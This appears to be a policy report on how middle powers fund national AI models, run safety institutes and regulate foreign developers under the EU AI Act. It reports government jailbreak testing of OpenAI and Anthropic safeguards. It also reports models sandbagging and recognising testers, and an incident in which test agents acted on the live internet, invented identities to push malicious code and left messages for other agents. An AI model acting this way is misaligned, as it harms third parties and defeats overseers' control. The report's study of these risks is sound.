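India has committed more than it has spent. In March 2024 the cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees (then about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, mostly for computing, startups, skills and applications. The government budgeted 20 billion rupees for the mission in 2025–26 and later cut that to 8 billion. Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, won the largest early share of the subsidised computing. It received 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a subsidy of nearly 1 billion rupees, or about $11 million. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. They are comparable to Apertus in size and cost, and well below the largest Korean models on both.

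### How much of the money is new

The €200 billion headline figure for the European Union's InvestAI initiative was far larger than its budget. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the figure in Paris in February 2025. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it through a separate group, the EU AI Champions Initiative. The Commission hoped to mobilise the other €50 billion, including €20 billion for the planned gigafactories.

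Even the €50 billion was not an appropriation, and the Commission identified no new EU money when it launched InvestAI. According to its press release, the first EU money would come from existing programmes, including Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU, and member states could add some of their regional development funds. The EU budget would take on part of the risk to attract other investors. The gigafactories may prove very useful, but they are computing centres, and the announcement did not fund a European rival to GPT or Claude.

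South Korea's figures need the same treatment. Chatham House records that the country announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025, about 190 times the reported cost of the model competition. The government's spending on chips is better documented. OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) describes a purchase of 13,000 chips for 1.46 trillion won, which three cloud companies will run for researchers and businesses as well as model developers. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung has proposed 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, in addition to the 4.7 trillion won for the frontier model. Model-building would receive a little under a fifth of the total, even in a year when the government has made it a priority.

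Switzerland has produced more downloadable models with its $20 million than the EU's InvestAI had at its launch, although the EU would rank far ahead if national programmes were compared by their announcements.

### What private companies managed with more

Mistral in Paris and Cohere in Toronto are private companies, so they show what developers in middle powers can do with freedom to hire and investors' money. By September 2025, Cohere had raised about $1.5 billion and Mistral about €2.8 billion, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Each had raised several times the total cost of the Korean competition.

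Both have built businesses selling models that banks and governments can run on their own systems. Mistral used 3,000 H200 chips to train Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters released in December 2025. Mistral's public customers include the French and German governments, which have formed a partnership with it and the software company SAP to supply AI for public administration from European data centres.

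Neither company had reached the frontier by August 2026. If Motif 3, which scored 47, was the best model on that index from outside the United States and China, every Mistral and Cohere model on it had scored lower. One index is a narrow measure, and this one doesn't cover price, privacy or customer service, on which these companies compete. But it suggests that a few billion dollars has so far been enough to build a viable company but not a leading model. Korea's new programme will have about twice Mistral's 2025 capital.

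### Are national models better in their own languages?

Sceptics argue that a national model will be worse than the best foreign ones even in the country's own language, because a stronger general model understands more. There was good evidence of this for Korean in 2024. Guijin Son and colleagues tested models on KMMLU, a set of 35,030 questions from original Korean exams. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered about 60% correctly, while Naver's HyperCLOVA X, the leading Korean commercial model, answered about 53% correctly. Polyglot-Ko, an open model made for Korean, did far worse than open models trained mainly on English and Chinese.

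Korean is comparatively easy for foreign developers because so much Korean text is online. Languages with little online text are harder, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that many global models handle Burmese, Lao and Khmer poorly. It also says that Malaysia's ILMU leads in Malay, but gives no scores to support this. ILMU dates from 2025, and several generations of frontier models have come out since. Some of the people who wrote the paper also worked on SEA-LION and Apertus, so they have an interest in whether governments build their own models.

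Part of the difficulty is measuring how well models handle a language. SEA-LION's developers found no good test sets for Lao or Khmer and had to create their own. Human experts are expensive, and a language model used to grade the answers may be weak in the language. The sceptics are probably right about large languages such as Korean but may well be wrong about small ones. A ministry could check this for its own language fairly cheaply by commissioning a test and running current foreign models on it before paying for a new model.

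If the foreign models fail, adapting one usually costs much less than starting again. SEA-LION's 70-billion-parameter model began as Meta's Llama. Its developers trained it further on 200 billion tokens, which took about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at $2 an hour. The Apertus run of the same size took almost 80 times as many chip-hours. Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, says it trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000 (Gordon, 2026, *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*). Its founder argues that governments do not need the most powerful models. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN has gone further and had the Chinese company MiniMax develop the Arabic model it presented in September 2026. That may give Arabic speakers a good product, but relying on a foreign company to develop it is a questionable form of independence.

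Local data is the scarce input. Christoph gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that collected recordings of its language and licenses them on terms that keep the benefits in the community. Such a collection remains useful after the model trained on it is obsolete, and a country can assemble one without training a model.

### Engineers, open research and secret data

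Supporters of national models often say that the model matters less than the people who learn to build it. The Korean results give this some support. The startups Motif and Upstage both produced models that Epoch AI lists as notable. Stanford University's AI Index counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, behind only the United States and China. Safety institutes or hospitals could hire engineers with that experience, so their skills would be valuable even if the models were not.

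The people these programmes train may not stay. *Buy versus Build an LLM* warns that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years. A programme that trains thirty people and loses the best five to California still benefits, but less than it budgeted for.

Apertus is easier to justify as research. Outsiders can inspect its training data to investigate why it behaves as it does, whereas most developers of open-weight models keep that data private. Christoph argues that the project belongs in a research or standards-setting budget, because Switzerland could have bought access to stronger models for a similar sum and because an open model gives the country nothing to withhold in a negotiation. The first point is a fair description of what Switzerland gave up, but the second seems less relevant, since the developers meant to give the model away.

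The need to protect secret or sensitive data is a good reason to control where a model runs, but a weaker reason to train one. A defence ministry can run a downloaded model on machines with no outside connection, and some companies will install a proprietary model inside a government's own cloud. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency, uses a purchased model with a private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter without sending any citizen's details to the model's developer. Training from scratch also gives a government control over what goes into the model, which matters if it fears hidden flaws in a foreign one.

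Britain is now testing whether customers will pay for that extra control. Cosine, a London startup, is building a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch for banks, defence contractors and other organisations that often cannot legally send their data to an American server. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme has given Cosine time on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. According to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*, eleven organisations had signed memoranda by June 2026 to help shape the model, but not contracts to buy it.

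Cosine had raised just $8 million and was aiming to deploy Lumen Sovereign at the end of 2026, so there are no results from its use yet. Cosine's coding models have done well on independent benchmarks, and the plan to cover about 30 regulated kinds of work is narrower than the label "sovereign frontier AI model" implies. Lumen Sovereign should be compared with a good open-weight model that a bank has adapted and installed on its own machines. If it does better at anti-money-laundering checks or at maintaining old defence software, it will have justified public support, even if its general ability is far below GPT-6 Astra's.

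## What have safety institutes produced?

A safety institute is harder to judge than a national model, which a public index can rank against its rivals. The institute's purpose is to prevent harm, and nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. But it is possible to check the evidence for each step by which an institute could make people safer.

A developer gives the institute access to a model, and the staff test it and find a problem. To prevent harm, the developer then repairs the model or its safeguards, or the government strengthens whatever people might use the model to attack. AISI has good public evidence for the steps up to and including the developers' repairs. There is much less evidence that its tests led to particular defensive steps by government, and nobody has measured how much harm its work has prevented.

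### AISI's money and people

AISI receives £66 million (about $89 million) a year and has more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI and used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, so it has more resources than its budget shows. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

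The £66 million is less than a quarter of the reported cost of South Korea's model competition, and less than Anthropic's average daily spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Yet AISI's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the institute as the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks.

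By the end of 2025 this team had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its then director (Beaumont, 2025). It had also published a study in *Science* of what makes AI persuasive, with over 76,000 participants. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and other governments, companies and universities use it. Countries without their own institute can benefit from this work, which is good for the world but weakens the case for every country to set one up.

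### Testing Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so defenders gain most from learning what it can do before then. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July.

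The testers used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model is given a known flaw and scored on how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The testers also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and 32 steps from first entry to final target, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

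| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws on which the model reached the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, but clearly ahead of any model people could already download. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

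These were preliminary results from a small set of tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained an attack route its designers had planted. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

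The testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full capabilities. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that customers use those models with the safeguards on. A criminal using a closed model has to get past its safeguards first, so the gap in what criminals can actually obtain is probably smaller than the one in the table.

AISI had already made a broader comparison of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. It found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed during 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). That finding helps governments decide how quickly to replace old hospital software, and neither AISI nor CAISI needed to train a model to produce it.

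### Safeguards that developers repaired

In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI uses against biological misuse of its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. The two teams met roughly weekly through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some guardrails removed and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

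AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says that in response it changed its software, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some classifiers, the programs that screen messages for dangerous content. It says it also closed gaps in its product settings that could let harmful material pass in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI's most striking example came from CAISI, which found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day.

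*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a similar account. Government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching only that jailbreak. It also improved its detection of coded requests. Anthropic does not separate AISI's findings from CAISI's, so this is weaker evidence of the British institute's own contribution.

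Both accounts come from companies that gain from looking responsible, but they are detailed and include admissions that could hurt the companies' image. AISI itself judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and in the process they set off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

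It is less clear how many real attacks this prevented. OpenAI had turned off its banning system for AISI and shared information that criminals lack, so outsiders might never have found some of the vulnerabilities. The institute's testing has made models harder to misuse and misuse easier to detect, but new vulnerabilities keep appearing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute examined.

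### What the government did with the findings

Britain's clearest defensive result so far comes from two pilot projects that used frontier AI to search government systems for weaknesses. They helped staff find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The Cabinet Office does not credit AISI's evaluations with this. AISI's role in emergency preparation is clearer. It has run exercises with national security officials and is now working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause a serious incident.

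The institute has also gained the prime minister's attention. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which he read from at a parliamentary committee the next day and then published on GOV.UK. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) reported that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The letter said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

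Their main conclusion was that, if nothing changes, AI might improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it. They wrote that the resulting harm could be significant, though they were "highly uncertain" about this too. They also told Burnham that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

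A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributes to the letter the widely repeated statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Those words appear to be Burnham's own. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript published by the MP who had asked the question, and in it the words come after the quotation from the letter. The directors' judgement was more guarded in the passages Burnham read out.

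Burnham responded with four principles for an agreement he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should keep control of AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check the developers' work, and governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from bad actors. He suggested some of the experts might work inside the companies' laboratories.

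Burnham had other reasons besides the letter for changing his tone. He said that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had also told him that intervention was needed. He mentioned reports to the National Cyber Security Centre of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI added the judgement of technically skilled people who worked for him and had no model to sell. Hogarth had called this "state capacity" in 2023. Without such people, a government would have had to rely on the companies or on outside campaigners.

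### Six smaller institutes

No other middle power has built anything on AISI's scale. Canada allotted its institute C$50 million over five years, which gives it about a twelfth of AISI's annual budget each year. Australia, which announced its institute in late 2025, set aside A$29.9 million to establish it, roughly a quarter of what AISI receives in one year. Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre it founded in 2022 with S$50 million for wider work on trustworthy technology.

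The other three institutes belong to larger organisations, so their budgets are hard to isolate. Japan's is part of a public information-technology agency, South Korea's is part of a state electronics laboratory, and India's is spread across universities under the IndiaAI Mission.

Their published work leans towards guidance, research and shared exercises. Japan's institute has issued guides to evaluating models and attacking their safeguards. In one joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, while Britain led the tests of hacking. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia also took part. Singapore's tests examined two models as agents and also checked how well models could judge an agent's behaviour. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly and treated the models' scores as secondary.

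At least five of the six have helped to publish tests of AI models, but regular public results on each new frontier model appear to come mostly from Britain and the United States. The cost of testing may keep it that way. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can underestimate a model's hacking ability and that the most informative ones may be expensive. A model can often get further on a hard task if the tester pays for it to keep working, so an institute with little computing power might report a reassuring result because it stopped the test early.

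A small institute would probably achieve more by doing work that AISI is unlikely to do. Singapore's work in several languages is a good example, since safeguards that hold in English may fail in Malay or Tamil. Canada would gain less from spending C$10 million a year to repeat British hacking tests whose results it can read for free.

### Did skill earn early access to Mythos?

Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations, including AISI, access to Claude Mythos before release. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, attribute AISI's access to its technical expertise and call safety capability Britain's main strategic leverage. If they are right, a middle power that tests models improves safety and also gives foreign developers a reason to deal with it.

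They offer no evidence for the cause, and the early history doesn't fit it well. AI companies promised Britain's taskforce early or priority access in June 2023, when it had hardly any researchers. The companies had other reasons to work with Britain, which was about to host the first AI safety summit, has close intelligence ties with the United States, and is home to Google DeepMind. Another country could hire 100 excellent testers and still not get the same access.

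The testers' skill better explains how the relationship grew. Anthropic writes that its work with the two institutes began as "initial consultations" and became continuous, with daily contact at critical times. It gave the testers unprotected models, documents about its safeguards and live scores from its classifiers. Sharing these things is risky, and a company would have little reason to do it with people who could not use them well. The companies also got free expert help. Anthropic says that governments have particular strengths in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how an attacker might behave.

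AISI's good relations with a developer did not prevent American export controls from cutting off its access in June 2026. It was testing Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 by late July. In October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", which suggests that the institute now needs the goodwill of the US government as well as of developers.

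### What tests can miss

Developers still grant access voluntarily, and they strongly influence what outsiders can learn and publish. Byrne raised this with Burnham at the committee, citing Anthropic's redaction of an outside evaluator's evidence. Few governments have given their testers any power to make developers cooperate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that almost no evaluation body in its sample had the power to act on what it found.

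Private organisations also do much of the same work. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, some of it by other outside partners. Anthropic pays members of the public who report flaws, and METR, which is not part of any government, evaluates frontier models. Others would surely have found some of the holes that AISI found. The case for a public institute is strongest where the work needs secret information about weapons or hostile states, and where ministers need advice from someone the developers do not pay. A government could hire a private evaluator for routine tests.

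Results also go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a realistic simulated attack on a company, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The best had got through more than half of it, at a cost of about £65 an attempt. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one such simulation, "The Last Ones", in two attempts out of ten, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site. By July the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. A minister still relying on the March result in July would have been badly misinformed. The simulation will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI has to keep building harder tests, so an institute, like a frontier model, is a continuing expense, though a far smaller one.

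More troubling, a model may behave well because it recognises a test. AISI found that models can deliberately do worse on its evaluations when told to, and it has been developing ways to detect this. The experiment doesn't show that models do so unprompted. AISI reports that in another experiment, an AI system identified the institute by name despite countermeasures, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. A system that can work out who is testing it may be able to adjust its behaviour, so a good result is harder to trust than a bad one.

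### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

In late July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, and the actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, about a fifth, and was responsible for 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs and was responsible for the other two. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate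 with agents working on the same problem, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI found no evidence of harm as a result.

AISI had made several mistakes or risky choices. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking, which was common practice in such tests. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people. In some runs, an error in the instructions led an agent to believe that it could not succeed by legitimate means, but agents in other runs broke the rules even when they had what they needed. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI did not notice until 28 July, when a general security alarm detected unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

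Critics can fairly say that AISI, a safety institute, exposed strangers to the danger it exists to prevent. AISI accepts much of this, admitting that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing about a similar accident at OpenAI that month, object to saying that such models went rogue, because this shifts attention from the people who removed the safeguards and failed to enforce any boundaries. Their objection applies equally to AISI.

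The incident was also a significant finding, since AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reports that AISI still does not know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. These were a few events under unusual conditions, so the one-in-five rate for Mythos 5 is weak evidence of how often it would misbehave for an ordinary customer.

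AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and begun adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress and checking old tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. It also plans an independent review by METR. Each of these precautions takes skilled staff and money, and any new institute that wants to test the strongest models will need them before it begins. For a country with Canada's or Australia's present budget, that could be a reason to work through AISI rather than copy it.

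## Can a country govern models it does not build?

AISI can find a dangerous flaw in a model, but it cannot order the developer to fix it. A country without a frontier developer usually has to get that power from its control over what companies may sell within its borders and what public bodies may buy. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a detailed survey of how middle powers use this control, and found a lot of activity but little binding law.

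### Twenty jurisdictions, 382 provisions

The survey covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Brazil, Kenya, Japan and South Korea. The researchers chose them for regional spread, political and economic weight, and the languages they could read, so the results do not describe middle powers in general. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they reviewed laws, official guidance, national strategies and pending bills, excluding anything on defence or national security.

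They looked for rules on assessing a model's risks, evaluating the model, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who must do what and whether the text is legally binding. They also recorded a gap when a full search found nothing. Claude proposed most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. This produced 382 provisions from 101 documents, plus 205 confirmed gaps.

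Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but this count overstates coverage. France and Germany count only because EU law applies there. Kenya and South Korea each have only one provision on incident reporting, and India and Singapore each have only one on risk assessment.

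Binding rules on evaluation are rarer still, at six out of 136. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges a model's developer to evaluate it, though their detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as doing so. South Korea places a model in its most powerful class only if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, is state of the art and meets a test of how severe its risks are. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would fall below that threshold. Britain has twelve binding provisions, all in laws on online safety or crime and policing, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

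The researchers counted what documents require. They did not observe whether companies file the reports, whether officials act on them, or whether anyone is safer as a result. Whether a rule is legally binding can also be a poor guide to whether companies follow it. Japan has no binding provisions in the survey, but a Japanese expert told the team that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The EU scores well partly because the researchers borrowed some of their definitions from EU law. The 22% figure is good evidence that binding law is scarce, but it doesn't show whether Japan's methods work worse than Europe's.

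### Testing without the power to act

Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The institutes in Canada, Japan, India, Australia and elsewhere can only measure and advise. AISI has no statutory mandate either.

This has become harder to defend as the institute's findings have grown more worrying. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation get louder. Giving AISI regulatory powers could reduce cooperation, because a developer that hands an unprotected model to advisers may be less open with people who can fine it. Parliament could reduce this problem by keeping AISI as an adviser and letting a separate regulator demand access and order repairs. Schwab and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of legal mandate rather than a lack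 of technical skill, so closing it would require a new law more than new money.

A smaller country could also rely on the EU's powers. Iradukunda, a researcher whom Schwab and colleagues cite, suggests that such countries keep their own records of serious incidents and share them with the AI Office, which can then question the developer. But the better-resourced partner would probably set the agenda.

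### What the EU requires

The EU offers the best test of whether a middle power can regulate foreign developers, because it has a large market and the most complete law. Its AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI in the EU, wherever they are based. In practice, the Commission applies these rules to models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025).

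The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", although its developer can argue that it doesn't. Switzerland's Apertus, trained with about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, falls between the two thresholds. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the higher threshold.

Since August 2025, developers of all general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission, developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission of those models, evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

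The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers major accidents, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over AI. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. Schwab and colleagues point out two weaknesses: the Code binds only its signatories, and even the EU's rules do not require an outside tester.

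On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

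### Four months of enforcement

The first serious cases arose just before the powers took effect. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

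The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order". He also mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that mentioning this power in connection with actual incidents was new.

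In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and it later asked for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026) summarises the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

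After four months, the EU had made developers answer questions, but it had not announced a fine or an order to change a model. That pace is normal for a new regulator but slow compared with that of the developers, who released several new models in the same period.

The Commission could also lose the argument, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers quickly contested the Act's reach. The Commission might answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, that a company can fail in its duty to assess risks even during internal research.

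### Different models or different paperwork?

Supporters of the AI Act hope it will work like the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the GDPR and then had little reason to run systems with weaker protections elsewhere. Christoph doubts this will happen again. As Schwab and colleagues describe his argument, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and add documents for European customers, which cost little compared with training. He makes an exception for frontier models, where European safety requirements might force changes to the model itself if officials specify those requirements early enough.

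Iradukunda thinks this exception matters most. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products companies build with it, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much. The Code would therefore become the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

Which argument is right probably depends on the safety measure. A developer can easily vary the filters around a model from one country to another. OpenAI gave AISI versions with some guardrails removed, so the same model can run with different protections. Varying what a model learned in training, or how well a company protects its weights from theft, is much harder. And if an evaluation for the EU reveals a flaw, the developer also knows about it when releasing the model elsewhere. As Schwab and colleagues present them, though, neither argument rests on a documented case of a developer changing a model because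 of the EU.

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases could supply one. Neither company is likely to keep a separate European laboratory with stronger containment, so an EU order to make internal tests safer would change how they work in California. If the research exemption protects them, the EU will have influence only when a model is close to release, which is too late to prevent this kind of accident.

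### Leicht's case against regulating from abroad

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that efforts like these no longer work and harm the people who promote them. He wrote in early 2026, before the Commission could enforce its rules. He was addressing AI safety campaigners, many of whom see middle powers mainly as a way to influence development in the United States and China.

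Leicht thinks that a developer facing a burdensome European rule will ask the American government for help, and that Europe fears retaliation too much to insist. The GDPR succeeded partly because officials negotiated it while few voters or presidents were paying attention, and companies had adapted before serious opposition formed. AI now gets that attention from the start. Leicht accepts that the Code's safety chapter is an effective way to apply the Act, but he doubts that what it adds to SB 53 justifies the effort. SB 53 is a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

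He thinks the harm is to credibility. A middle power has limited influence in Washington. Campaigners who want to use it to push for rules that benefit the whole world seem indifferent to their own country's interests, so ministers stop listening to them about national AI strategy or defences against misuse, where they could be useful. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import.

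Events have weakened some of Leicht's argument. The delays he mentions mostly affected a different part of the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the act, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on time. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, and EU leaders hope this will make a global agreement easier. But Leicht had expected even a Democratic administration to dislike European regulation of American companies, and the presidency has not changed hands.

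His central prediction remains untested because the Commission has not yet imposed a large fine or serious restriction on a developer. The first one will show whether a developer can get Washington to block it, possibly by threatening to withdraw models from Europe.

His claim about credibility is harder to check because he supports it with his own reading of politics and cites no interviews or polling. It has also become less persuasive since the summer. According to an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, AI systems attacked European computer systems in this year's incidents. A minister who wants safer testing in California can now present it as protection for companies at home, so national interest and global safety conflict less than they did when he made the claim.

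Another reply, from Schwab and colleagues, is that governments have mostly taken Leicht's advice already. The great majority of the provisions in their survey concern how people buy and use AI, and few apply to the companies that build it. This suggests that Leicht disagrees more with campaigners than with governments.

### Governing use and preparing for misuse

Leicht would rather have middle powers prepare for the effects of foreign models. He expects criminals to target them early, since their populations are rich and their governments have paid less attention to AI. European countries are already spending more on defence, and he thinks some of that money could fund technology to protect people from dangerous AI abilities before those abilities spread. He also wants safety campaigners to work on the economy. If American AI companies take income from a middle power's workers, its government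 will find it hard to tax those companies and compensate the workers.

Rules on how AI is used can be effective where a regulator already has authority. Schwab and colleagues found 55 recommendations from bodies that could enforce them, 15 of which came from four documents for the financial sector. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence. In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

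The weakness of this method is that old rules were written for older kinds of harm. A bank may have to report a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious transaction. If an AI model fails in a way that causes none of these, there may be no requirement to report it, however serious it is.

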